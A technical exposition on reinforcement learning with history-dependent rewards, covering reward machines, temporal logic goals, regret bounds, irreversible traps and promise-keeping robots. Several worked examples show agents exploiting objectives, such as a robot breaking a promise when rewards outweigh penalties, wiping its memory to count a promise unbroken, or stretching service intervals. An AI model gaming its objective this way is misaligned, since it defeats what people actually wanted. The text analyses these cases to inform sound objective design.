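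*DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) uses a version of LTL for finite runs, which suits tasks that end. Every formula in this version has an equivalent finite automaton. In the worst case, the automaton's size grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length n, roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, although in practice it is often small.

The last step is to turn acceptance into reward. The obvious method, a reward of 1 for every visit to an accepting state, can favour the wrong policy when rewards are discounted. Suppose the goal is to water a field infinitely often. With probability 0.8, a new pipe would deliver water every day, and otherwise it would never work. Carrying water by hand is certain to work, but delivers water only every second day. Carrying is better because it achieves the goal with probability 1, compared with 0.8 for the pipe. With γ = 0.9, however, the pipe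 has an expected return of 0.8 · 10 = 8 and carrying only 1/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.3. A discount factor closer to 1 does not help, because the pipe still averages a reward of 0.8 per day and carrying 0.5.

Abate and colleagues mention that more refined objectives correct this bias. According to Yang and colleagues, several of these have an adjustable parameter, and the learned policy becomes optimal for the formula as the parameter approaches a limit. For some of them, a value short of the limit is enough, but that value depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. Le and colleagues, who showed that no Markov reward makes a car visit the petrol station exactly once, instead translate any LTL formula into a reward machine for which every policy with the highest long-run average reward also has the highest satisfaction probability.

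### Verdicts and grades

*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) compares temporal logic formulas and reward machines to two styles of programming, since a formula specifies what to reward and a machine specifies how. In practice, the biggest difference is that a formula only distinguishes success from failure.

Taking turns, for example, is the formula

G(Ann → X Ben) ∧ G(Ben → X Ann).

A run that gives Ann two turns in a row at the start and then alternates for a century fails the formula, and so does a run in which Ben never gets a turn. If the device makes a random mistake in 1% of steps, it will eventually give someone two turns in a row under any policy. Every policy then satisfies the formula with probability 0, so the formula provides no signal that favors alternating. The reward machine still gives a higher return to a policy that alternates 99% of the time.

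A drawback of grades is that a large enough reward can outweigh any penalty. Suppose work in the second room now earns 3 per step, even after the promise is broken. Breaking the promise is then worth −10 + 0.9 · 30 = 17, while keeping it is still worth 10. A penalty of 20 would deter the robot, but not if the work earned 4 per step. Under the formula G ¬enter, no amount of work makes up for an entry, but the formula also gives the robot no reason to work. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* proposes a hybrid that lets a designer state some requirements as formulas and others as graded rewards.

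Reward machines can also distinguish some histories that LTL over finite runs cannot. For example, a reward machine with two memory states can record whether Ann has had an even or odd number of turns. LTL over finite runs cannot express this because, as Umili and colleagues note, it covers only part of what finite automata can recognise.

### What finite memory cannot hold

Neither reward machines nor LTL can keep an exact count without an upper limit. Suppose a reward machine with n memory states could always determine whether Ann and Ben have had the same number of turns. There are n + 1 histories in which Ann has had 0, 1, 2, …, n turns and Ben none. These outnumber the memory states, so two of them, with i and j turns for Ann, must end in the same memory state. If Ben then has i turns in each, the totals are equal in the first case and unequal in the second, but the machine is in the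 same memory state and has given the same rewards for Ben's turns in both. It therefore cannot distinguish the two cases. The argument also applies to LTL, since every formula has an equivalent deterministic automaton with finitely many states.

Keeping an exact count requires memory that can grow. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters to the reward machine, and two counters are in principle enough to compute anything a computer can. But the product process has a separate state for every combination of counter values, which slows learning.

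Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, instead add a stack, a list where the machine can add and remove symbols only at the top. In their example, a learner must find a treasure in a maze and return by the same path. The machine puts each move on the stack as the learner goes in. At each step back, the learner must reverse the move on top, which the machine then removes.

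After up to 20 moves in four directions, there are about 1.5 trillion possible stacks, too many for a table with an entry for each. But the next move on the way out depends only on the top symbol. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also study policies that see only the top k symbols, and k = 1 is enough in the maze. The learner then has to distinguish five cases, one for each direction and one for the empty stack.

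A stack also solves the problem of equal totals for Ann and Ben. When one of them is ahead by n turns, the stack holds n symbols, each marked with that person's name. The stack can grow without limit, but a policy that gives the next turn to whoever is behind only needs to check whether the top symbol is "Ann" or "Ben", or whether the stack is empty.

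## Ergodicity and what regret bounds need from the environment

A reward machine or an automaton turns a history-dependent preference into a Markov reward on the product process. Regret bounds require such a reward, but they also depend on the transitions, in particular on whether the learner can get back from the states its actions lead to.

### Four classes of decision processes

Theorists classify decision processes by which states a learner can reach from which others. With small changes, the pump example can illustrate each class. A stationary policy here uses the same rule at every step and depends only on the current state.

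| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | Every stationary policy keeps returning to every state | Both settings sometimes jam the pump, and repair always works |
| Communicating | For any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second | Only the fast setting jams the pump, and repair always works |
| Weakly communicating | The same, apart from some states that every policy eventually leaves for good | The same pump, delivered in a box that nobody can use again |
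| Multichain | None | A pump that nobody can repair |

Each class includes the ones above it. The pump in the second row is not ergodic, because a farmer who always runs it slowly never sees it jammed. In the first row, the farmer learns about jams whatever they do.

The meaning of "ergodic" varies between fields. Some computer scientists call a process ergodic if it is merely communicating. Economists call a process ergodic if one person's average over time equals the average over all possible outcomes at a single moment.

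In the first three classes, the best long-run average reward is the same from every state, so a learner can still achieve it after any finite number of mistakes. In a multichain process, the best average reward can depend on the state. For the pump that nobody can repair, it is 0.7 while the pump is running and 0 once it has jammed. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) argues that practically every real system with irrevocable decisions is multichain. For example, a machine that drives down a steep slope may be unable to climb back up. The paper's learning methods require the learner to know in advance which states each action can lead to.

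### The diameter

Even if recovery is possible, it may take a long time. Jaksch and colleagues measure this by the diameter D, the largest expected time needed to get from one state to another by the fastest policy:

D = max over s ≠ s′ of min over π of E[number of steps from s to s′ under π].

For the pump in the second row, D = 2, because the fast setting jams it soonest, in two steps on average, and repairing it takes one step. The diameter is finite exactly when the process is communicating, so it is infinite for the pump in the box and for the one that nobody can repair.

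### Optimism under uncertainty

Jaksch and colleagues' algorithm, UCRL2, follows a principle called optimism under uncertainty: when the data leave several possibilities open, the learner acts on the most favourable one. It repeats three steps:

1. Estimate all rewards and transition probabilities, with a margin of error that shrinks like 1/√N after N tries.
2. Among all the processes within these margins, find one with the highest achievable average reward, and a policy that is nearly the best for it.
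3. Follow this policy until the number of times the learner has taken some action in some state has doubled.

Suppose a learner knows everything about the repairable pump except the probability p that the fast setting jams it. Always running fast earns 1/(1 + p) per step. After 20 tries with ten jams, a 95% margin of error allows values of p from about 0.3 to 0.7. If p were 0.3, the fast setting would earn 0.77 per step, more than the 0.7 from the slow one, so an optimistic learner keeps running the pump fast. Further tries narrow the margin, and when it excludes all values below 3/7 ≈ 0.43, the learner switches to the slow setting. An optimistic learner can therefore correct its mistakes using the data they produce, as long as it can continue after making them.

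Jaksch and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, UCRL2 satisfies

Regret(T) ≤ 34·D·S·√(A·T·log(T/δ)) for every T > 1,

where S and A are again the numbers of states and actions. The diameter appears because it limits how much a wrong prediction can cost. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no state can be worth more than D above any other: from the worse state, the learner could walk to the better one in D steps on average and lose at most 1 per step on the way. Overestimating the chance of reaching a good state by one percentage point therefore inflates the predicted value by at most D/100.

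The constants in the regret bound are large. For the repairable pump with δ = 0.05, the bound on the average loss is 0.79 per step after a million steps, which is more than the best policy earns. It falls to 0.09 after 100 million steps and to 0.01 after ten billion. If each repair attempt succeeded with probability 1/1000, D would be 1000, and the bound would exceed 1 per step for the first 270 billion steps. A finite diameter therefore doesn't provide a useful guarantee for somebody who needs the pump for ten years.

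The diameter can also be large when there is little danger. A pump that jams once in 1,000 fast steps and takes one step to repair has a diameter of 1,000 too, since it takes that long to reach the jammed state. But starting out jammed lowers the total reward by only about one step's worth, compared with 700 for the pump that takes 1,000 attempts to repair. This difference in total reward between the best and worst starting states is the span. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues, 2019) lists several algorithms whose regret bounds depend on the span instead of the diameter, including the paper's own, which must be given an upper limit on the span in advance.

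Wei and colleagues also obtain a lower order of regret under a stronger assumption. Their algorithm for weakly communicating processes has regret of order T^(2/3), while a second algorithm, for ergodic processes only, has regret of order √T. For a million steps, these are 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring all other factors.

### A lower bound, and the results of 2025

No algorithm can do much better than √T on every communicating process. Jaksch and colleagues proved that for any algorithm and any sufficiently large S, A, D and T, there is a process on which the expected regret is at least

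0.015·√(D·S·A·T).

With S = A = 10, D = 100 and a million steps, the lower bound on regret is 1,500. The proof uses many copies of a two-state process, with a reward of 0 in one state and 1 in the other. In the state with reward 0, almost every candidate action leads to the other state with the same small probability, about 4/D. One action in one copy has a slightly higher probability. To find it, a learner has to compare many actions that usually have no visible effect, and a larger diameter makes each comparison slower.

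The special action's advantage in this proof shrinks as T grows, so the learner faces a different process for each length of run. On a fixed process, regret can grow much more slowly. Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, proved that any learner that does well on all communicating processes has a regret of at least

K(M)·log T + o(log T)

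on a process M, where the last term becomes negligible compared with log T. Researchers had known such a result for ergodic processes since the 1980s. The communicating case is harder because the learner has to travel between regions to compare them. If several regions are equally good, it must keep visiting all of them, and much more often than the bad ones. Calculating K(M) is itself at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) presents an algorithm that achieves K(M)·log T on every communicating process, without resets, which settles the leading term.

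An algorithm can have low total regret and still behave badly for long stretches. Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*, show that UCRL2 and similar algorithms return to bad policies for longer and longer periods. This happens because of the doubling rule, under which a learner that has taken an action 1,000 times in some state may take it there another 1,000 times before recomputing its policy. Their replacement rule has the learner recompute after a relative increase in visits that shrinks over time. The loss during a period of exploration then grows logarithmically with the period's length instead of linearly. They prove this for ergodic processes, and for communicating ones if the learner knows which transitions are possible.

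Wei and colleagues' bound for weakly communicating processes needs only a finite span, but UCRL2's bound and the 2025 results assume a finite diameter. Jaksch and colleagues call their UCRL2 bound "vacuous" when the diameter is infinite, and the algorithm itself can also fail, even in an environment without dangers. After the farmer unpacks the pump, UCRL2 still assumes that the boxed state might give the maximum reward and that every action has a tiny chance of leading back to it, so it never settles on the best policy. An upper limit on the span solves this problem because it limits how attractive an unexplored state can be.

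### Why regret is linear when a mistake is permanent

An infinite diameter can also be a sign of real danger. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and a second action, which the learner has never tried, permanently fixes the reward at 1 per step in the good world or 0 per step in the bad world. The learner knows all this except which world it is in.

Let q be the probability that the learner tries the second action by step T/2. q is the same in both worlds because the learner observes the same things in each until it tries that action.

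- In the bad world, the best policy earns 0.5 per step. A learner that tries the second action by step T/2 loses 0.5 on each of at least T/2 later steps, so its expected regret is at least q·T/4.
- In the good world, the best policy earns 1 per step. A learner that has not tried the second action by step T/2 has lost 0.5 on each of T/2 steps, so its expected regret is at least (1 − q)·T/4.

The two lower bounds add up to T/4, so the regret is at least T/8 in one of the worlds, or 125,000 over a million steps. This holds for every algorithm, including randomized ones, however much computing power it has.

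In Jaksch and colleagues' lower bound, the learner can gather information while losing an amount of reward that becomes negligible over a long run. Here, the only informative action can trap the learner in the bad state permanently. If the learner could leave that state after D steps on average, one try would add about D/2 to its regret, which would also become negligible over a long enough run.

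*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a version of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Wei and colleagues describe the weakly communicating condition as necessary for low regret, and *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) shows that it is also sufficient for a learner to succeed in a single run. The condition is necessary only for learners with no other source of information, such as a designer who tells them in advance which actions are unsafe or a mentor they can ask. Most of the theory instead assumes, in one of three ways, that the learner can recover from every error.

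### Resets and recoverability

A reset limits the damage from a trap to the rest of the episode. With episodes of H steps, the learner can try the unknown action at the start of the first episode. In the bad world it loses at most H/2 in that episode, and it can choose the right action in every later one. But a reset has to restore everything that matters, which is impossible after a driverless car has hit somebody.

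Leike proposes a weaker condition, recoverability, which doesn't require the environment to be Markov or to have finitely many states. Let one learner follow the best policy until step t, and another follow any other policy, however bad. From step t on, both follow the best policy. The environment is recoverable if the difference in what they can expect vanishes as t grows:

sup over π of |E_{π*}[V*(h_t)] − E_π[V*(h_t)]| → 0 as t → ∞.

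Here h_t is the history before step t, and V*(h_t) is the best value achievable from that point. Value is a weighted average of future rewards, so it doesn't shrink just because time passes.

Even the repairable pump violates this condition when the discount factor is 0.9. A policy that runs the pump fast just before step t leaves it jammed with probability ½. The best achievable value is 0.7 from a running pump and 0.9 · 0.7 = 0.63 from a jammed one, so the expected difference is 0.035, however large t is. This difference vanishes only if the learner gives later rewards relatively more weight as time passes, so that one lost step matters less and less. Leike suggests giving the reward at step t a weight of e^(−√t)/√t. One step then accounts for about 0.5% of the remaining weight at step 10,000 and 0.05% at step one million.

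By Leike's theorem, regret is sublinear if the environment is recoverable, the discounting is suitable, and the expected gap between V*(h_t) and the value of the learner's policy goes to zero, where h_t is now the learner's own history. The discounting is unsuitable if it lengthens the learner's horizon too quickly. If the horizon grows in proportion to t, the learner may repeatedly spend a fixed share of the whole run exploring.

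Thompson sampling has this property in any countable class of environments that contains the true one. The learner draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, then draws again. Leike's theorem shows that the learner's regret is sublinear in recoverable environments, even when transitions and rewards depend on the full history. The theorem is asymptotic, so it doesn't show how fast average regret falls.

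Without recoverability, a learner that maximizes discounted value can have linear regret even if it knows the environment perfectly, because regret counts all steps equally while discounting gives later steps less weight. With a discount factor of 0.3, running the irreparable pump fast until it breaks is worth 1/(1 − 0.15) ≈ 1.18, and running it slowly forever is worth 0.7/0.7 = 1. A farmer with this discount factor therefore runs the pump fast and, once it breaks, loses 0.7 at every step compared with running it slowly.

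### Asymptotic optimality and traps

The third way to assume that errors are recoverable is to ignore their consequences and judge the learner only from where it has landed. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call a policy π strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class,

V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞,

where h_t is the history that π itself has produced. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of this gap over time goes to zero.

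In the example with two worlds, a learner that immediately tries the unknown action meets the strong standard even if it lands in the bad world, since no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent that deliberately enters a "hell" it cannot escape counts as optimal. They consider this problem unavoidable for learning in non-ergodic environments.

A learner that always plays safe fails even the weak standard, because in the good world its value stays 0.5 below the best value. The two worlds look the same until the learner tries the unknown action, so it can meet the standard in the good world only by taking an action that would ruin it in the bad one. The standard therefore not only permits entering the trap but also requires the learner to risk it.

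Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, extend this to all environments that a computer can simulate, including random ones. They assume that no policy in the true environment achieves nearly the maximum reward forever, since an agent following such a policy would have no reason to explore. They then prove that if a recognisable situation keeps recurring, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will carry out any given computable plan in that situation, for any given number of steps, infinitely often.

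The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent stops trying some plan after n attempts. There is another environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent tries the plan once more, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both. In the second environment, it keeps forgoing the maximum reward, so the gap between its value and the optimal value doesn't go to zero, and the agent is not asymptotically optimal.

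If the plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the agent survives n tries with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. With ε = 0.01, this is about 0.00004 after 1,000 tries. The agent can avoid this only if opportunities for destruction stop occurring. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world could lose every means of destroying itself only by losing most of its abilities. They concede that the word does not fit a chess program, which never had such means, so their theorem does not imply that every learner ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

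The proof also depends on the agent being unable to rule out much about its environment. An agent that knows its environment has a few states and fixed transition probabilities can stop trying an action after enough samples. That may still be too late, since a single fast step can ruin the irreparable pump. Cohen and colleagues note that learners designed for low regret in ergodic processes are known to fall into traps when the environment contains them. Their own result is more troubling because asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement than low regret.

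An agent that meets the strong standard in all these environments also has to explore at random. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy meets it, at least for computable discount functions. For example, if "up" pays 0.5 and "down" pays 0, a deterministic agent that meets the standard must eventually stop making long runs of "down". It then fails in another environment that looks the same to it, but where a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 forever. Cohen and colleagues describe a randomised agent, Inq, that meets the standard under ordinary discounting. It explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn.

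### Bayesian agents that stop exploring

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible environment, and updates these probabilities as data come in. It chooses the policy with the highest expected value under its current beliefs, so it explores only when it expects to gain more reward than it gives up by exploring. The best-known theoretical example is AIXI, whose prior covers all computable environments. Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that it eventually stops exploring.

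In a small example from Cohen and colleagues, action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5, while action 1 gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability ½ to action 1 always giving 0, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each i = 0, 1, 2, …. Its discount factor is 0.9, and values are again weighted averages.

At step 0, action 1 already pays with probability ¼. Trying it once, and returning to action 0 if it fails, is worth

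¼ · 1 + ¾ · 0.9 · 0.5 ≈ 0.59,

compared with 0.5 for never trying it. So the agent explores. Now suppose that it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every i up to 100 and raises the probability that action 1 will never pay to 102/103. Another try at any later time is worth at most

(102/103) · 0.9 · 0.5 + (1/103) · 1 ≈ 0.46,

which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries action 1 again. The same calculation shows that a failure at step 9 is already enough. If action 1 starts to pay at step 200, the agent misses half of the available reward forever, although nothing in this environment is dangerous and a single further try would have revealed the change.

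Leike restates Orseau's general theorem that no Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, or in any larger class. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring when further exploration isn't worth the risk, and doing so may be what keeps the agent running in a world with traps.

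The prior determines how sensible this caution is. Leike shows that an agent can start with a "dogmatic" prior, under which departing from a certain policy probably leads to hell. As long as that policy earns a modest reward, the agent never tests this belief and so never learns that it is false. If the prior instead underestimates real dangers, the agent may discover its error only after it is in a trap.

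The conflict between caution and learning disappears if mistakes can be undone and the agent becomes more patient over time. Leike cites a proof by Hutter that a Bayesian agent whose prior covers only finite ergodic Markov decision processes is strongly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon keeps growing. Exploring such a process to a given accuracy takes a fixed number of steps, and the reward lost during those steps becomes negligible as the horizon grows.

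## How a remembered past makes a reversible world irreversible

The robot that promised to stay out of the second room can walk back and forth between its two rooms, so its world is communicating. However, regret bounds for history-dependent rewards apply to the product process, where a state also includes the memory. Adding a memory can make it impossible to return to an earlier state, even if the robot can still reach every place in the world.

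### Two small products

The machine that serves Ann or Ben has a single world state, and after the first turn its memory is either "Ann" or "Ben". Serving Ben changes the memory from "Ann" to "Ben" in one step, and serving Ann changes it back in one step, so the diameter of these two states is 1. With the start state "nobody yet" included, the product is only weakly communicating, like the pump in its box, because every policy leaves that state after one step and never returns. A machine that serves Ann twice in a row loses one point and can alternate again from the next step.

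The promise machine gives three reachable pairs of room and memory. The table shows the smallest number of steps from each pair to each other pair:

| From | To first room, kept | To first room, broken | To second room, broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First room, kept | – | 2 | 1 |
| First room, broken | Impossible | – | 1 |
| Second room, broken | Impossible | 1 | – |

The world alone has a diameter of 1, but the product has an infinite diameter and isn't even weakly communicating. Because the two "broken" pairs can reach each other, weak communication would require every policy to eventually leave the remaining pair for good. But a robot that always works alone in the first room stays in that pair forever, so the product is multichain. The best average reward is 1 while the promise is kept and 0.5 after the robot has broken it, which makes the "broken" pairs a trap. In a run of a million steps,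 a robot that enters the second room early earns about 500,000 less reward than one that never enters.

This trap differs from the unrepairable pump in that a designer wrote it down. A learner that can read the reward machine sees that nothing leads from "broken" to "kept". If it also knows which actions lead into the second room, it can keep its promise without experimenting. But if it has to find out where an unmarked door leads, it is like a farmer trying the fast setting for the first time. The imagined experiences that Toro Icarte and colleagues use do not solve this problem. After going through the door, the robot can still learn the best policy for a kept promise, but only another robot will be able to use that policy.

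Even with an arrow from "broken" to "kept", there is a way back only if the world can produce the event on that arrow. If only Ben can forgive the robot and Ben has moved away, the product still has an infinite diameter.

### The price of an apology

Suppose the robot can apologise in the first room, which earns nothing, and people accept each apology with probability 0.01. Acceptance returns the memory to "kept". From the second room, the robot needs one step to go back and 100 attempts on average, so

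D = 1 + 1/0.01 = 101.

If people accepted every apology, the diameter D would be 2. The regret bound for UCRL2, the optimistic algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, is proportional to D, so people's reluctance to forgive makes the bound about 50 times as large. Ignoring logarithms, the learner needs about 2,500 times as many steps before the bound on its average loss falls to the same level.

Breaking a promise now loses the robot a finite amount of reward, 112 on average: 11 for entering the second room, which earns −10 instead of 1, 1 for the step spent going back, and 100 for the apologies. Working under supervision instead of apologising would lose it 0.5 per step forever, so a robot that maximises its long-run average reward apologises until somebody accepts.

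A robot that discounts the future may not bother. Apologising until somebody accepts is worth more than supervised work only if

0.01γ/(1 − 0.99γ) > 0.5, or γ > 0.990.

With a discount factor of 0.9, apologising is worth about 0.8 and supervised work is worth 5. The diameter measures how quickly the robot could repair the damage, but the robot's objective may give it no reason to.

Easy forgiveness improves the regret bound but gives the robot less reason to keep its promise. If people accept every apology at once, the robot loses only 13 by breaking the promise. If it were offered a one-off job worth 20 in the second room, it would go in, apologise and gain 7 overall, whereas with the reluctant people it would stay out.

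### Regret bounds for reward machines

For products that are communicating, Bourel and colleagues developed UCRL-PRM, a version of UCRL2 for reward machines. The learner sees both the world state and the memory state but doesn't know the transition probabilities of either. With 100 world states and 10 memory states, UCRL2 would treat each of the 1,000 pairs as a separate state. The world moves in the same way whatever the memory state, so UCRL-PRM estimates the two sets of transitions separately.

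Let O be the number of world states, Q the number of memory states, A the number of actions, E the largest number of relevant events in any memory state, and D× the diameter of the product. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret over T steps is at most

- D×·O·Q·√(A·T) for UCRL2;
- D×·√((O²·A + Q²·E)·T) for the simpler of two versions of UCRL-PRM.

With O = 100, Q = 10, A = 4 and E = 5, the factor multiplying D×·√T is 2,000 for UCRL2 and about 200 for UCRL-PRM. The other version of UCRL-PRM does even better if each action has only a few possible results.

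For deterministic reward machines, Bourel and colleagues also replace most of the diameter with a smaller quantity. A wrong prediction about the next step can only confuse memory states that might come next, so only the time it takes to get from one of these to another matters, wherever the learner is in the world. They call the largest such time the restricted diameter of the current pair.

In the example, the memory states form a ring, and each event moves the memory one place in either direction. These events can happen in only one of the world's two states, which occurs with a fixed probability at each step. With 20 memory states and a probability of 0.1, the most distant pairs are about 101 steps apart, but the restricted diameters are 21 and 10.

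The full diameter still appears in a second, usually smaller, term of the bound, so the bound guarantees nothing if the diameter is infinite. Even without that term, the restricted diameter would not help the promise robot, because when the robot is in the first room with its promise kept, its next state can be either "kept" or "broken", and it cannot get from "broken" to "kept".

Bourel and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For sufficiently long runs and large diameters, there are processes with deterministic reward machines on which every algorithm has an expected regret of at least order

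√(D×·O·A·T),

even if the learner knows the machine and its rewards. Knowing exactly what people want therefore does not remove the cost of a large diameter, because the learner still has to discover how the world works. Both bounds compare the learner with a policy that uses the same reward machine, so low regret is no evidence that the machine describes people's wishes correctly.

With temporal logic, the product is often not communicating. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2025) avoids the problem by learning in episodes. Regret is the sum of how far each episode's policy falls short of the best probability of satisfying the formula, and after K episodes it is of order √K. The learner must know a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. Each reset must also restore both the memory and the world. A simulator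 can do this, but moving a real robot back to its starting room does not undo an earlier violation of the formula.

### A memory that the learner may wipe

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, do without resets of the world and restrict the goals to absolute liveness properties. A successful run still satisfies such a goal if any finite stretch of behaviour is added before it. A formula φ that some run can satisfy is an absolute liveness property exactly when it is equivalent to F φ, "eventually φ". An example is G F service, which means servicing the pump again and again.

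Absolute liveness is stricter than ordinary liveness, which only requires that every finite beginning can still lead to success. The goal "greet the customer in the first step, or deliver something eventually" meets the ordinary requirement, because a delivery is always still possible. It is not absolutely live, because a run that starts with a greeting and never includes a delivery succeeds, but adding an idle step at the start makes it fail.

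Even an absolute liveness goal can produce a product that is not communicating. Suppose the robot should eventually settle in one of the two rooms, whichever it likes:

F G first ∨ F G second.

The automaton that Kazemi and colleagues use for a goal of this form must at some point commit to one of the two alternatives, and it cannot switch afterwards. The robot can still walk to either room and stay there, so only the automaton's record of progress is irreversible.

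Kazemi and colleagues therefore add a reset action that returns the automaton to its start state and leaves the world unchanged. The learner gets a reward of 1 for each accepting transition of the automaton, a penalty c for each reset, and 0 otherwise. If the world is communicating, so is the new product, because the robot can get from any pair to any other by walking to the place where it started, resetting the automaton, and continuing as if the run had just begun.

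The penalty must be large enough to make wiping the memory forever a bad policy. If every policy that keeps doing so does it in at least 1% of steps, c = −100 is enough, because the average reward is then at most

0.01 · (−100) + 0.99 · 1 = −0.01.

A policy that eventually stops wiping its memory earns at least 0. If any policy can satisfy the goal, the best policy of this kind does so after its last wipe. The steps before that wipe don't prevent the run from succeeding, because there are only finitely many of them.

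The proof covers policies that depend only on the current pair. A robot with unlimited memory could stay in a room for one step, leave and wipe its memory, then stay for two steps, then three, and so on. The penalties would become so rare that its average reward approached the maximum, even though it never stayed in the room permanently. The penalty is also hard to set in practice, because its size depends on how often policies use the new action in the long run, which depends on transition probabilities the learner does not know.

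With a suitable penalty, a version of Q-learning for average reward converges in the limit to a policy that satisfies the goal with the highest possible probability, provided the learner keeps trying every action in every pair. If the world is only weakly communicating, the proof requires goals that also remain satisfied when any finite beginning is removed, as G F service does.

Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones designed for episodes. For each method and test problem, they tried 200 random combinations of settings, each in a single run of 10 million steps. On many problems, no combination worked for the earlier methods. The new method had at least one successful combination on every problem, though some combinations failed. When the earlier methods could use resets and the researchers tuned all three by hand, none was consistently fastest. On a problem with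 16 world states, the new method took 1 second and the others took 20 and 10 seconds, but on one with 1,296 states, the new method took 16 seconds and the others took about 3 seconds.

Kazemi and colleagues also combine these goals with graded rewards. Suppose the robot earns 1 per step while it works, and servicing the pump takes two steps that earn nothing. If it works for k steps between services, it earns an average of k/(k + 2) per step, which is 0.99 for k = 198. The robot can reach an average of 1 and still satisfy G F service by lengthening the intervals without limit, although few farmers would consider that regular service.

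### Goals that the past cannot spoil

The definition of absolute liveness implies a limit on what the construction can do for human preferences, though this is an inference and not an experimental result. Under an absolute liveness goal, any continuation that would have succeeded at the start still succeeds later, whatever has happened in between, so the past can help fulfil the goal but can't spoil it. Keeping a promise is not such a goal, because a robot that has already broken its word can no longer succeed by behaving well.

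The class therefore excludes permanent bans and promises with deadlines, because adding a forbidden entry or a late delivery to the start of a successful run makes it fail. It even excludes promises without deadlines, G(promise → F delivery), because a run with no promises and no deliveries satisfies that formula but fails it if a promise is added at the start.

Kazemi and colleagues point out that one can turn any satisfiable formula φ into an absolute liveness goal by asking for F φ instead, which only requires φ to hold from some step on. For a promise with a deadline, this would mean that the robot eventually starts delivering on time and continues to do so. It could break its first thousand promises and still succeed. For the ban, suppose the original formula is G(ban → G ¬enter) and somebody bans the robot from a room once. There are no further bans after that day, so the original formula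 holds trivially from then on, and the new goal allows the robot to enter the room every day.

Adding the memory-wiping action to the promise machine doesn't solve the problem either. The product would become communicating, but only because the robot could declare its promise unbroken whenever it accepted the penalty. Wiping the memory is harmless if the memory only tracks progress towards a goal that is still open, but if people care about the recorded event itself, only they can decide that it no longer counts.

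A designer can tell the two cases apart by comparing histories that end in the same world state. For the robot that should settle in either room, the same continuations succeed after every such history, so the trap exists only in the automaton. After a broken promise, people want supervision they did not want before, so the trap is part of the preference. Letting old events fade, as Kumar and Yeoh do with past allocations, would also make the trap escapable, but it would replace the preference with a more forgiving one.

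### Do people allow repair?

If most people forgive broken promises after a while, a machine that never leaves its "broken" state misrepresents them, and the infinite diameter is the designer's mistake. Vanberg's experiment could not show whether people forgive in this way. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had 262 participants play seven rounds, each with a partner they believed stayed the same throughout. In each round, a participant could keep $6 or pass it to the partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers had fixed the partner's choices in advance: nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five.

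Before each of the two bad rounds, half of the participants received a written message saying that the partner would return $12. All participants saw the same choices, but only those who received the messages saw the partner break its word. Among participants who received no later message, the estimated long-run share who pass the money is about 89% without the false messages and 52% with them. These estimates are extrapolated from a few rounds of good behaviour, so the exact gap is uncertain.

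Some participants received a new promise before the third round. The promise raised the share who passed in that round by 58 percentage points if the partner had not lied before, but by only about 7 points if the partner had. In the long run, it made no significant difference in either case. An apology alone had no significant effect at any stage, though it might have been more convincing if it had offered compensation.

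The experiment made trust easier to recover than it often is outside the laboratory, because participants learned what their partner would have returned even when they kept the money themselves. Someone who breaks off contact never sees the other side improve, so the improvement cannot restore their trust.

The experiment also did not measure lasting grievance separately from lower trust. A participant who keeps the money may simply expect the partner to cheat again, a prediction that a long enough record of good behaviour should correct. A preference about the broken promise itself could remain after the prediction has changed.

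In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) studied a robot's broken promise. Their 82 participants played a shooting game against a small humanoid robot, which promised not to freeze their spaceship but froze it in the third round. The robot called this either a mistake or a success, and later either apologised or denied having done it. At their first opportunity, 22% of participants froze the robot's ship in return after an apology, and 44% after a denial. When the robot had frozen their ship deliberately and then denied it, 60% of participants retaliated.

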